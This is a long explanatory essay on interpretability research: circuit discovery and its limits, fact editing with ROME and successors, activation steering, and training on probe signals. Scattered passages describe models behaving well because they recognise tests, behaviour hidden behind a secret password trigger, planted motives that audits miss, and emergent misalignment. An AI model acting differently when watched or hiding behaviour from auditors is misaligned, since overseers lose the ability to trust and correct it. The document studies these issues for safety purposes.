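Turner and colleagues suspect that their choice of units causes the problem. If the model treats 100 word endings alike and follows all of them with the same 100 word beginnings, that takes 10,000 weights between individual tokens but only one between the two groups. Better units might make most of the remaining weights unnecessary. This is plausible, but nobody has found such units even for this tiny model. The measurements also don't scale well, since estimating a weight's helpfulness took a billion tokens of text.

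### Several explanations for one network

Even after a researcher removes the useless connections, several explanations may still fit. The counting network from the first section computes h₁ − 2h₂, and the obvious reading is "count the inputs that are on, and if both are on, subtract two". The formula can also be written as (h₁ − h₂) − h₂. On the four possible inputs, h₁ − h₂ is 1 whenever at least one input is on, so another reading is "check whether at least one input is on, and subtract one if both are". Both readings give the same output after every intervention on h₁ and h₂ because they describe the same formula.

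Researchers call this problem non-identifiability. For the counting network, we could prefer the first reading because h₁ and h₂ are actual units, whereas no unit holds "at least one". That argument doesn't help much with a language model, where features usually don't line up with units because of superposition.

The choice between two explanations hardly matters to an engineer if they agree on every input and every intervention, but it matters more if they agree only on the cases that somebody tested. Drori's pruning produced dozens of circuits for one pronoun task, and many used a shortcut that the full model didn't rely on. Zhong and colleagues found networks that run several algorithms for modular addition in parallel, so the question of which algorithm a network uses may not have a single answer.

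Stricter tests rule out more wrong explanations. Bushnaq and colleagues found, while tracing how their parts interact, that adversarial removals were important for identifying the parts the model needs. They think this casts some doubt on circuits that other researchers found with weaker tests.

Self-repair makes testing harder. When researchers remove one part of a language model, later parts sometimes compensate, so a part the model normally relies on can look unimportant. In December 2025, Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind listed this among the obstacles to full reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Removing parts in combination partly addresses this problem. If a method wrongly labels both a part and its backup as unimportant, an adversary can expose the mistake by removing both.

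An explanation may also hold for only some inputs. A mathematician commenting on Leo Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) asked whether researchers might find a good explanation for every small region of the data but none that covers all of it. Nobody has ruled this out for language models. Researchers would then have a large collection of local explanations and would need to know which one applied to a new input.

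### Proofs that finding circuits is hard

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* that many versions of the circuit-finding problem are intractable, meaning that the time needed to solve them grows explosively with the size of the network, unless a widely held belief in computer science is wrong. Adolfi and van Rooij (2023) had argued in *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition* that the difficulty would remain even if researchers overcame many practical obstacles or settled for approximate answers.

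For example, suppose a network takes a list of yes-or-no inputs, and one of its units turns on only if those inputs solve a particular logic puzzle. Removing that unit can change the output only if the puzzle has a solution, so determining whether it ever does means determining whether the puzzle has a solution. ReLU networks can represent any logic puzzle of this kind, and no known method solves all of them quickly.

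These worst-case proofs show that no efficient method can work for every possible network, but the networks people train are a small and unusual subset. Similarly, Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved in the late 1980s that training a network of just three units is intractable in the worst case, yet gradient descent now trains networks with hundreds of billions of weights. It doesn't have to find the best possible weights, and the problems people give it are not the ones constructed for the proof.

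Reverse-engineering might turn out the same way. Huang and colleagues were able to reduce a 16-million-line program to three lines because the network had learned something simple. Adolfi and colleagues also proved that some less ambitious questions about circuits are tractable, and *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) pursues automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees. But a company can tell whether training has worked by testing the model, while a researcher who finds a plausible circuit can't easily tell whether a better explanation exists.

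The worst case also matters more if someone has deliberately hidden a behaviour. A network could check for a secret password the way a computer's login system does. Someone inspecting the network might find the check but have no practical way to work out the password.

### Facts that follow no rule

Faster algorithms would not help if no short explanation exists. A model might store which of 200 countries each of a million towns is in. If the towns were assigned to countries at random, each would take about 7.6 bits to record, and no program could store the full list in much less than 7.6 million bits. Real towns are a little more predictable, since a town whose name ends in "-ville" is more likely to be in France than in Japan. A model can learn thousands of such clues, which save some space but make the explanation messier.

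Nanda's team similarly thinks that language models have some clear structure that drives the main features of their behaviour, along with a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also improve performance. In their view, interpretability has succeeded with the clear structure and made little progress on the rest.

A commenter on Gao's post argued that this rules out full human understanding, because the world is very detailed, a model inherits much of that detail, and no person can hold it all in mind. Gao might reply that a person only needs to look up the relevant detail for each question. The commenter countered that a perfect answer also requires showing that nothing elsewhere in the model overrides it, which again requires all the detail. A less demanding aim would be an answer that is probably right. The commenter had once been more hopeful about that, but thought that self-repair makes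 it difficult in practice, and that at this point little would distinguish ambitious work from pragmatic work.

I think the best reply to the argument from stored facts is that understanding a database doesn't require reading every record.

An engineer can learn how software looks up a town's country, and check that every record has the same form, without learning where any of the towns are. If a model stores its facts in a similarly orderly way, its "program" could be short despite the large amount of data. This argument is weaker for safety, because a dangerous behaviour could be stored much like a fact, as one odd response to one rare input, and somebody would still have to search the records to find it.

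### Can AI systems do the reading?

AI systems could solve much of the problem of size. A language model that read 10,000 tokens of examples for each of 149 million parts would read about 1.5 trillion tokens, fewer than companies use to train a large model. Ho wrote that Goodfire already uses automated agents for its interpretability research and has seen promising results. Nanda's team also considers it progress that agents can now carry out some investigations.

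Writing descriptions is easier than getting them right. Bushnaq and colleagues' automatic labels missed that two parts of their model mainly respond to the tokens just after the start of a text, which the researchers noticed themselves. In the weight-by-weight tests of the previous section, few weights in the sparse models had a description that passed the strictest test, and almost none did in an ordinary model. Agents have had mixed results on larger questions, and the one that looked for a planted motive usually failed to find it.

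Checking descriptions also takes far more computation than writing them. Suppose researchers test one description of each part once, by removing the part and running a trillion-parameter model on a million tokens. For 149 million parts, that comes to 149 trillion tokens. Training on a token takes about three times as much computation as running the model on it, so the tests would take roughly as much computation as training the model on 50 trillion tokens, which is on the scale of a full training run. Testing each part only on text where it is active would take much less computation, but researchers would also want to test more than one description per part, and to test parts in combination.

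Without such checks, people have to trust the AI system that does the reading. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a forum post, warns that a tool for putting activations into words might report that a model was reasoning about being evaluated when its activations contain no such reasoning. This worry is realistic because the natural language autoencoders described earlier do invent details. A more capable system may make fewer mistakes, but the ones it makes may be more convincing.

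People could check a random sample of the descriptions to get a good estimate of the average error rate, but they would probably miss anything rare. If 100 of the 149 million parts carried out a dangerous behaviour and the reader had misdescribed all of them, a sample of 1,000 parts would have less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of including any of them. Tests that a program can run on every part, such as removing it and measuring the effect, don't have this weakness, but for now they are much better at showing that a part matters than at showing what it does.

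### Should researchers still aim for full understanding?

Nanda, who led the work that decoded modular addition, once hoped the field would fully reverse-engineer AI models. By July 2025, when Rob Wiblin interviewed him for the *80,000 Hours* podcast, he no longer expected this. The introduction to the interview suggests that identifying 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should help people cope, though imperfectly, if they combine it with other safety methods.

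In December his team announced that it had moved from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to what it calls pragmatic interpretability. Its researchers now choose a problem that matters for safety, find a task on current models that measures progress on it, and try the simplest methods first. They gave several reasons for the change:

- Sparse dictionaries still leave substantial errors, which show no sign of going away.
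- Models built to be readable show no sign of becoming cheap enough to use at the frontier.
- Models now act over many steps, using tools and sampling their own text as they go, which makes the algorithm that needs explaining much more complicated.
- The team puts enough weight on very capable AI arriving within two to five years that it particularly values work that pays off in that time.

Their main example is a safety test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which the model behaved well partly because it recognised it was being tested. Researchers at Anthropic reduced this effect by subtracting a direction from the activations. Nanda pointed out in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, that they had found this direction from a single pair of prompts, and said that the field's attempts at near-complete understanding had been useless for the purpose. This is good evidence that some important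 problems don't require full understanding. It is weaker evidence about problems that nobody knows to look for, since the researchers already suspected what was wrong.

The team describes full reverse-engineering as one bet among several and wants people to judge it by whether it helps with real tasks. It doesn't claim that ambitious work should stop. It accepts that open-ended research may produce the biggest breakthroughs, though its members disagree about how much of this research to do.

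Gao, who worked on OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers, argues, speaking for himself rather than his team, that the ambitious aim of full understanding is still worth pursuing. He compares pragmatic methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, which can mislead the programmer, and full understanding to using a proper debugger. He also expects future AI to be very different from current models, so a method that works for unknown reasons might fail on them without warning. Knowing why a method works would give researchers a better idea of when it will stop working.

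As evidence of progress, Gao points to a well-known circuit from 2022 that involved more than two dozen whole attention heads, each with 64 channels, and didn't explain the neurons. His team's circuits for behaviours of roughly similar complexity need about half a dozen channels and neurons. He acknowledges that the comparison isn't quite fair, because his team trained new models to be readable while the older work explained an existing one. He hopes that better measures of understanding will lead to a readable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018, and that studying it would help researchers build a readable GPT-2.

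Gao also says that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest available measures. He finds this encouraging because it leaves plenty of room to measure improvement, but it also shows how far the field is from its goal. His plan depends on finding patterns in small models that recur in larger ones. Induction heads are one such pattern, but it is not yet clear how many others there are.

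Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott are more sceptical than Nanda's team. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), they argue that neural networks are complex systems whose behaviour doesn't reduce to a few simple mechanisms, so an explanation short enough for a person to follow would leave out too much. They think years of effort have produced little of practical use, and recommend working from the top down, starting with large-scale patterns in a model's activations.

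Ho draws the opposite conclusion from the comparison with complex systems. Biologists have learned a great deal despite imperfect measurements, whereas researchers can observe every number in a neural network and repeat an experiment as often as they like. He adds that the field is young and small, and that models seem to organise concepts in ways people can recognise. For example, Goodfire found that a model trained on DNA represents where species belong on the tree of life. Goodfire sells interpretability, so it has an interest in being optimistic. Ho accepts that nobody knows how much of a model's behaviour researchers can eventually explain. Biology is also a weak precedent for full reverse-engineering, because biologists have cured diseases without a complete account of any animal.

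Christopher Potts of Stanford University disputes the claim that interpretability has had no practical use. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, he notes that the discovery of induction heads led to better designs for another type of language model, and that a finding about how image models use certain tokens helped improve those models. These benefits came from partial understanding, so they support Nanda's approach at least as much as Gao's.

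### Amodei's target for 2027

In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. This goal is much less ambitious than reverse-engineering a model, since a tool could detect a problem without explaining how the model produces it.

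As of October 2026, published results fall well short of even that. Probes can detect some properties that researchers choose in advance, and natural language autoencoders have helped trace at least one unexpected fault to its source in the training data. But the auditing agent succeeded only 12–15% of the time at finding a single motive that researchers had planted. It would also be hard to tell whether anyone had met the target, because nobody has a complete list of a model's problems to check a tool's findings against.

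## Can a model be changed by editing its weights or activations directly?

Researchers can edit a model without fully understanding it. By changing a small part of the weights, they can make a language model say that the Space Needle is in Paris or complete every emoticon with a surprised face. But these edits often fail to carry over to new contexts and often have unintended side effects. They are also much simpler than changing a model's goal.

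A good edit should change the target behaviour however a user words the request. It should also change answers that depend on the edited fact, so that a model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris also tells visitors to bring euros. It should leave everything else unchanged and persist through further training.

### Rewriting one fact

The best-known way to edit a fact is Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They first looked for where GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, recalls a fact. They ran a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", then ran it again with noise added to the words "Space Needle", which tended to stop the model from answering "Seattle". In a third run they kept the noise but restored one activation from the first run. If the probability of "Seattle" recovered,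 that activation carried information about the fact.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one activation in a middle layer, at the last token of the subject's name, raised it by 8.7 points. Most of this effect came from the feed-forward layers rather than from attention.

ROME treats the second weight matrix W of such a block as a lookup table. Its input, the key k, represents the subject, and its output, the value v, represents what the model recalls about it. To get the key, Meng and colleagues averaged the neurons' activations on "Space Needle" after various random openings. They then used gradient descent to find a value that makes the model answer "Paris", with a penalty for changing how it continues "The Space Needle is a". The new matrix is

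W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

C is a table calculated from the keys in a sample of Wikipedia text. It limits the edit's effect on common keys, because W′ is the matrix that changes the outputs for the sampled keys least among all those that turn k into v.

A two-dimensional example shows what this can and can't do. Let W be the identity matrix, so the layer copies its input. The edit should make it map k = (1, 0) to v = (0, 1). If C is also the identity, Λ = (−1, 1) and W′ has the rows (0, 0) and (1, 1). The last column of the table uses a different C, computed from a sample in which (0.6, 0.8) occurs nine times and the other two inputs once each.

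| Input | Output before | Output after | Output after, if (0.6, 0.8) is common |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.64, 0.36) |
| (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.4) | (0.51, 0.89) |

With the simple C, the edit doesn't affect (0, 1), which is at right angles to the key, while (0.6, 0.8) overlaps with the key by 0.6 and gets 60% of the change. When (0.6, 0.8) is common, it gets only 9% of the change, but the edit now spoils the output for (0, 1). The formula reduces the edit's effect on common inputs but increases it on rare ones, which ordinary tests are less likely to cover.

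Superposition makes some side effects unavoidable. In the first section's example, three features shared two dimensions as arrows at 120° to one another. Any two of the arrows span the whole plane, so an edit to the matrix that preserves its output for two features can't change its output for the third. If all three are equally common, using ROME's formula to change the output for one feature changes the output for each of the others by half as much in the opposite direction. A language model has thousands of dimensions, so its features typically overlap much less, but small disturbances can add up over many edits.

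Meng and colleagues tested ROME on GPT-2 XL with 7,500 false facts, editing one at a time. After the edit, the model preferred the new answer to the old one in every case, and in 96.4% of cases when the prompt was reworded. For similar subjects that the edit should not affect, the model preferred the correct answer 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before the edit. Ordinary fine-tuning, which trains the model further on the new fact, reduced that figure to 40.4%. After an edit saying that Pierre Curie worked in medicine, the model described him as a physician and credited him with the first vaccine. It still wrongly placed another physicist, Robert Millikan, in astronomy, as it had before the edit.

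Meng and colleagues meant ROME as a tool for studying how models store facts rather than as a practical way to update them. Each edit works in only one direction, so a model edited to name the Space Needle as Seattle's landmark needs a second edit to give Seattle as the Space Needle's location.

### Does it help to know where a fact is stored?

ROME edits a middle layer because restoring activations there had the largest effect on average. But in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found that an edit doesn't necessarily work best where the model stores the fact. They took 652 facts known to GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, located each one with Meng and colleagues' tracing method, and tried editing it at nine different layers.

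At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between the tracing result and edit success was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. Many facts seemed to be stored outside the layers that researchers normally edit, but editing those layers worked anyway.

The edits nearly always succeeded at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues got similar results with other editing methods. They also designed a version of the task that closely resembled tracing, and there the tracing results predicted success to some extent. Always editing an early-to-middle layer still worked better than choosing the layer from the tracing results.

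One possible explanation is that every layer adds to the same residual stream, so an edit can override a stored fact by adding a stronger signal, without erasing it. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the fact was stored where the researcher made the change, and the old fact may still be in the weights. The result concerns only which layer matters most, and a more detailed account of the mechanism could still be a better guide to editing.

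### Edited facts in ordinary use

Most editing methods got their high scores on lenient tests. Researchers often asked the edited model exactly the question they had used for the edit, gave it the correct earlier tokens of the answer before it predicted each next one, and cut off the output at the length of the right answer. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) let edited models answer freely and had another language model judge the answers. One edited model correctly named Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen as the first winner of the Nobel Prize in physics, then kept repeating his name. The usual test would have cut off the repetition and marked the answer correct.

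Across six methods, edits to Llama-2-7b-chat succeeded 38.5% of the time under these conditions, compared with about 96% in the usual tests. The table gives results for Llama-3-8b, which has 8 billion parameters. MEMIT, a successor to ROME, can insert many facts at once. GRACE and WISE keep new facts in separate memories.

| Method | One edit, usual test | One edit, realistic test | 1,000 edits in sequence, realistic test | Unrelated knowledge kept after 1,000 edits |
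|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning (FT-M) | 100% | 56.0% | 22.9% | 0.4% |
| ROME (refined version) | 98.7% | 69.1% | 0.1% | 0% |
| MEMIT | 96.7% | 64.9% | 0% | 0% |
| GRACE | 99.9% | 1.8% | 2.2% | 100% |
| WISE | 91.0% | 12.1% | 7.2% | 10.4% |

GRACE preserved everything else but was nearly useless for adding knowledge. *UniEdit* (2025) found the same pattern: GRACE held up well over many edits, but the edits hardly carried over to related questions. Methods that change the original weights cause damage that builds up. When Yang and colleagues used MEMIT to insert five batches of 20 facts, later batches disrupted earlier ones and were less successful. MEMIT did better when inserting all 1,000 facts at once, but its success rate stayed below 30%.

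AlphaEdit, a more recent method, tries to prevent this by restricting each change to directions that the model's existing knowledge barely uses. *Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization* (2025) describes it as able to handle up to 3,000 edits in sequence, and *Beyond Memorization* (2025) found it the most stable method over 100 edits to medical knowledge. But a September preprint, *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (Anand, 2026), found that after 1,000 AlphaEdit edits, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored only 27.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gives 25%. Anand estimated the statistics behind the method from fewer samples than usual, which may have contributed. In all, three of the five combinations of model and method fell to about the level of guessing, while the standard measure of edit success stayed at 100%.

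An edited model may lose other abilities even if it still does well on exams. Anand tested whether models answer from memory or from a retrieved document when the two disagree, using only facts that the edits had not touched. One set of edits used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small matrices added to the model's weights. After 1,000 cautious LoRA edits, the model's MMLU score was unchanged at 62.75%, but its accuracy on questions with a mixture of correct, outdated and misleading documents fell from 59.2% to 47.1%.

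The evidence is mixed for Anand's claim that this is a specific effect of editing rather than general damage. Those edits also raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 9.8 to 29. Random changes to the weights that raised perplexity to 26 harmed the model's judgement of documents almost as much, although they also cut its MMLU score to 37%. The experiment is stronger evidence that serious damage may not show up in an exam score.

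Edits also often fail to change what follows from a fact. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) looked at models edited to give English instead of French as the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux. The models also completed "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". The edits seem to have linked her name to that word largely regardless of the rest of the sentence. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) had more success by training models on stories that include the new fact and on questions that require reasoning from it. Its edits remained fairly stable over five successive batches, but the method is closer to ordinary training than to rewriting a known mechanism.

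Further training can undo an edit. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) found that edited facts are less durable than those learned in the original training, possibly because a typical edit changes only a few layers and uses only one phrasing of the fact. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) found that later fine-tuning removes AlphaEdit's changes more easily than MEMIT's. It attributes this to AlphaEdit putting new facts in directions the model's existing knowledge doesn't use, where further training can easily overwrite them. Using those directions reduces an edit's side effects, but if this explanation is right, it also makes the edit less permanent.

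### Steering

Steering changes the activations while the model runs. The simplest way to find a steering direction is to collect activations from two sets of prompts, one with the desired property and one without, and subtract the averages:

d = (average activation with the property) − (average activation without it)

h′ = h + αd

Here h is an activation vector in one layer and α sets the strength. A negative α pushes h away from the property. Researchers can also use a sparse autoencoder entry or a probe's weights as the added vector. To remove a direction completely, they subtract the part of h that lies along it. If they add the same vector at every token, they can make the change permanent by building it into a bias, so steering and weight editing overlap.

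Weak steering may have no visible effect, while strong steering tends to make the text repetitive or incoherent. Strong steering does this partly because the model rescales its activations before each layer uses them. Suppose h has length 10, and d has length 1 and is at right angles to h. With α = 5, rescaling h + αd to length 10 shrinks the h part to 89% of its original length. With α = 30, the h part shrinks to 32%, so the next layer receives mostly the steering vector and much less information about the text.

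Steering also affects outputs where the property is irrelevant. For example, a direction added at every token to make a model more cautious will affect its recipes as well as its medical advice. A probe can switch the steering on only when it is needed, but then the probe's mistakes also affect the result.

AxBench, a benchmark that Wu, Arora and colleagues published in 2025, compared steering with other ways to make two Gemma models include a given concept in their answers. It scored each answer on whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent, and an answer that failed completely on any of these scored zero overall. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by fine-tuning. Steering with sparse autoencoder features was not competitive.

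Steering still has uses. A prompt is a good way to get something the model will readily do when asked, but it may be less useful for suppressing a tendency that the model doesn't report or that persists despite instructions. Steering is also convenient for experiments, because researchers can vary its strength and switch it off without retraining the model.

### Rewriting a part with a known job

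ROME calculates a change from one subject's name. Another approach is to find a part of the model that already does the relevant job and change what it does. Bushnaq and colleagues tried this on the 67-million-parameter model they had split into simple parts, each of which reads one direction and writes another. In one layer they found six parts that respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but little or not at all to a colon elsewhere.

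They changed the output of one of these parts to strongly promote the token "o", aiming to make the model complete every emoticon as a surprised face without affecting other text. The edit relied on the part's ability to distinguish emoticons from other punctuation, because promoting "o" after every colon would have ruined ordinary sentences.

This edit is mathematically similar to ROME's. If r is the direction the part reads, and u and u′ are the old and new directions it writes, the edit adds (u′ − u)rᵀ to the weight matrix. This changes the output for any input that overlaps with r, as happened with (0.6, 0.8) in the example above. But ROME has to construct a reading direction for each new fact, whereas here the model had already learned one that picks out emoticons.

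The edit had the intended effect on emoticons. To check for other changes, Bushnaq and colleagues compared the model's predictions before and after the edit, for the 20 tokens on either side of each place where the part mattered and for text in general. They also used LoRA to train versions of the model to produce the same emoticons while changing as little else as possible. With 10 training examples, LoRA disturbed the surrounding text less than the hand edit did, but disturbed text in general more. With 947 examples, it disturbed both less than the hand edit did.

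Goodfire's *Paper Summary* describes the side effects of the hand edit and of fine-tuning as similarly low, but acknowledges a performance gap. The full paper is more cautious, calling the example "cherry picked" because the model had a few parts that dealt almost exclusively with emoticons. It also notes that the edit was the first technique the researchers tried. But the LoRA versions benefited from the decomposition too, since it had identified which places in the text to use as training examples. A hand edit may be more useful when a developer has no labelled examples or wants to know what the change consists of.

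Removing parts of a model can also have a fairly specific effect. Given the input "< u , v", the same model assigns the closing symbol ">" a probability of 55%. Removing two of the parts that promote that symbol lowers the probability to 5%, and the model favours other delimiters. It still predicts that the bracket will close, but no longer predicts the matching kind.

*Weights Read and Write Features*, by Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, tests on larger models whether removing parts of the weights mainly affects the intended features. Its method learns weight parts together with activation features, so that each part corresponds to one feature. The researchers decomposed one weight matrix in each of three models. They chose features found by a separately trained sparse autoencoder, removed the weight parts estimated to affect those features most, and measured how much the chosen features changed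 relative to all the others.

The table shows how many times better these removals were than removing the same number of parts at random. The last two columns are for parts found with Bushnaq and colleagues' method.

| Model | New method, one feature | New method, up to 50 features | Earlier method, one feature | Earlier method, up to 50 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3.1 | 2.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
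| Gemma-2-2B | 2.7 | 1.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 6.7 | 11.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

The earlier method therefore did no better than chance, and sometimes worse. This doesn't contradict the emoticon edit. Bushnaq and colleagues had decomposed a whole small model and chosen a promising part by hand, whereas here the method had to work on single matrices in larger models. A version of the transcoder, which the new study also treats as a way of splitting weights, did better than the new method on Gemma, with scores of 4.3 and 4.0.

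Beating a random edit is a low standard. On Qwen-3-8B, the change in a single target feature was about 5% as large as the change in the other features. Some of those other changes may be legitimate, since removing "French" should probably also affect features for French towns, but the test doesn't separate legitimate changes from accidental damage. It also measures the model's internal features rather than its behavior, and it covers only removal, which is easier than making a part do something new.

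### How far is this from editing a goal?

A fact is a convenient target because it has a subject whose name gives ROME a key, whereas a disposition such as honesty has no equivalent. *CounterMoral* (2026) applies ROME and other methods to moral judgements, taking ROME's key from the last word or part-word of the phrase that describes an action. Even a perfect edit of this kind changes the model's verdict on one action, not whatever leads it to approve or disapprove of actions in general. Making a model honest this way would take an edit for every situation in which it might lie, and a thousand edits are enough to severely damage many models. Performance can drop after far fewer edits. On Llama-3.1-8B, a method from *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) fell from an overall score of 67.3% after 20 edits to 59.2% after 40.

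Steering comes closer, because one direction can affect many situations at once. But a trait like deceptiveness may have more than one direction. Boxo and colleagues found many using probes, so removing one could leave the rest. It is also unclear whether a direction that helps detect deception causes it.

Rewriting the mechanism behind a goal would require finding it first, and the mechanism behind even a simple choice of pronoun is hard to find. In the 67-million-parameter model, Bushnaq and colleagues found six parts that are enough to produce "her" after "The princess lost". But when an adversary could restore any of the other parts, wholly or partly, the probability of "her" fell from 90% to less than 0.05%. A larger set of 150 parts was much more robust, but still didn't capture everything relevant. Nobody knows whether a goal in a frontier model would be more concentrated than this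 or spread much more widely.

It would also be hard to tell whether the edit had worked. A researcher who edits a fact can ask the model about it, but even for facts the standard tests missed serious failures. If a model stops lying in every test, the edit may have removed the tendency to lie, or it may only be overriding that tendency in the situations tested. Hase and colleagues' results suggest that the second is possible, since their edits often succeeded at layers where the fact did not seem to be stored.

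## Can training on internal signals remove unintended behaviour?

Training based only on outputs treats two models alike if they give the same answers for different reasons. Suppose one model admits its mistakes because it keeps track of what is true, while another admits them only on the kinds of question its supervisor checks. Both earn the same reward on those questions, so training strengthens both habits, but the models will behave differently once the supervisor stops checking. If the difference shows in their activations, a developer could in principle train on it.

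Training can also change a model more broadly than the edits in the previous section, which altered a finished model in a few places. It can adjust every weight over thousands of examples, so it is suited to changing a disposition that affects many situations.

### Rewarding what a probe reads

Reinforcement learning samples several answers to a prompt and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. The simplest way to use an internal signal is to put a probe's score into the reward:

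r = r_task − λ·p(h)

Here p(h) is the probe's estimate, between 0 and 1, that the activations h show the unwanted property, and λ sets how much that estimate lowers the reward. Suppose two answers both earn a task reward of 1, and the probe scores them 0.9 and 0.1. With λ = 0.5, their rewards become 0.55 and 0.95, so training favours the answer with the lower probe score.

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire, 2026) used probes this way to reduce hallucinations, or false claims stated as fact, in Google's Gemma 3 12B. Checking a long answer normally requires a large model to look up each claim on the web. The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro do this for a set of Gemma's answers, then trained probes to predict Gemini's verdicts from Gemma's activations. One probe finds the claims in a text and another estimates whether each is false. When a claim looks false, Gemma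 must keep, retract or correct it in a side conversation. Two more probes score the retractions and corrections, and Gemma's reward is that score multiplied by ratings for legibility and relevance.

The model in training writes a correction, a frozen copy of the original Gemma processes the text, and the reward probes read the copy's activations. The model in training therefore can't raise its reward by changing how it represents a claim internally, only by writing something different. But two models that write the same text get the same reward, even if different internal processes produced it. The method uses internal signals to score text with little compute, and doesn't solve the problem at the start of this section.

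Hallucinations fell by 58% when the system generated 32 candidate corrections for each suspect claim and chose among them using the probes. The researchers split this figure into three parts:

| Source of the reduction | Reduction in hallucinations |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims to begin with | 10% |
| With corrections inserted as it writes, the model makes fewer false claims in the rest of the answer | 35% |
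| Retractions and corrections deal with the false claims themselves | 13% |

Applying the same monitoring to the original Gemma and inserting corrections into its answers reduced hallucinations by roughly 31%, about half of the headline figure, without any reinforcement learning. The monitoring detected 56% of the trained model's hallucinations, and the model mishandled 42% of those.

Gemma made about 63 checkable claims per answer both before and after training, so its lower error rate didn't come from saying less. Its scores on most standard benchmarks barely changed, but its MMLU score fell from 69.2 to 67.2. Prasad and colleagues also audited the labels by hand, which mattered because Gemini both supplied the training labels and graded the final results.

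The strongest argument for using activations is that the probes did nearly 15 percentage points better than Gemma's own ratings when the researchers used each to choose among 256 candidate corrections. Gemma's activations therefore held information about the quality of its corrections that was missing from its ratings. Using the probes also cost less, at about $3,800 to compute rewards for the first 300 training steps, compared with an estimated $344,000 for Gemini with web search.

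### Penalising features in the model being trained

The loss can also include a penalty on internal features. *BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) used one against emergent misalignment, in which a model that learns one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts misbehaving elsewhere. For example, a model fine-tuned to give incorrect financial advice may also give harmful answers to questions unrelated to money.

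They first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on bad financial advice to produce a misaligned version. They then looked for sparse autoencoder entries whose strength had changed, and kept 20 that passed two tests. Steering the original model along the entry's direction had to make it misbehave more, and steering the misaligned model the opposite way had to make it misbehave less. Finally, they fine-tuned the original model again with this loss:

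loss = ordinary loss + λ · Σ max(0, z − z₀)²

Here z is an entry's strength in the model being trained and z₀ is its strength in a frozen copy of the original on the same text. If an entry's strength is 2 in the original, a rise to 5 gives a penalty of 9 and a fall to 1 gives none. For entries that weaken in the misaligned model, the signs are reversed. Unlike Goodfire's reward, this penalty depends on the trained model's own activations, and gradient descent can change those activations to reduce it.

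Without the penalty, 40% of the model's answers to unrelated test prompts were misaligned. This fell to 21% with λ = 1,000 and to 2.8% with λ = 100,000, but at the higher setting 12% of answers were incoherent. Freezing the layers after the one with the penalty largely avoided the incoherence, and misalignment fell from 38% to 3%.

Penalising the 20 entries also worked when models were fine-tuned on other subjects. Averaged over six domains, including bad health advice, bad legal advice and insecure code, the penalty reduced emergent misalignment by 93%. The models remained almost as willing to give the bad advice they had been trained on. This was a demanding test, because the penalty had to stop bad behaviour from spreading without removing it from its original domain. Penalties on randomly chosen entries didn't have the same effect.

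But Ustaomeroglu and Qu found those entries by letting the model become misaligned once and comparing it with the original. A developer who hadn't noticed the misalignment would have nothing to compare. Also, when they trained for more than one pass through the data, misalignment gradually came back even under strong penalties, apparently through other features in the same layer.

### Supplying a trait so that the model doesn't learn it

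Penalties discourage behaviour that the training data encourages. In their 2025 work on persona vectors, Chen and colleagues proposed preventative steering, which aims to make it unnecessary for the model to learn that behaviour. A persona vector is a steering direction for a character trait, such as sycophancy. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that researchers can extract one automatically from a written description of the trait.

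Preventative steering adds the vector to the model's activations during fine-tuning, rather than subtracting it from a finished model. Training updates the weights as usual, and the developer stops adding the vector when training ends.

A simple example with one number shows why adding an unwanted trait during training should help. Let w be how strongly the model's weights express the trait, and suppose the model fits the training data best when the weights and the vector together contribute 1. Ordinary training, without the vector, minimises (1 − w)² and ends with w = 1. If the vector already contributes 1, training minimises (1 − (w + 1))² and ends with w = 0. The model fits the data without its weights learning the trait, so none of the trait remains when the vector is removed. The developer has to choose the vector's strength carefully, because with a contribution of 0.5 the weights would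 still learn half the trait, and with a contribution of 2 they would end at −1, pushing the model in the opposite direction.

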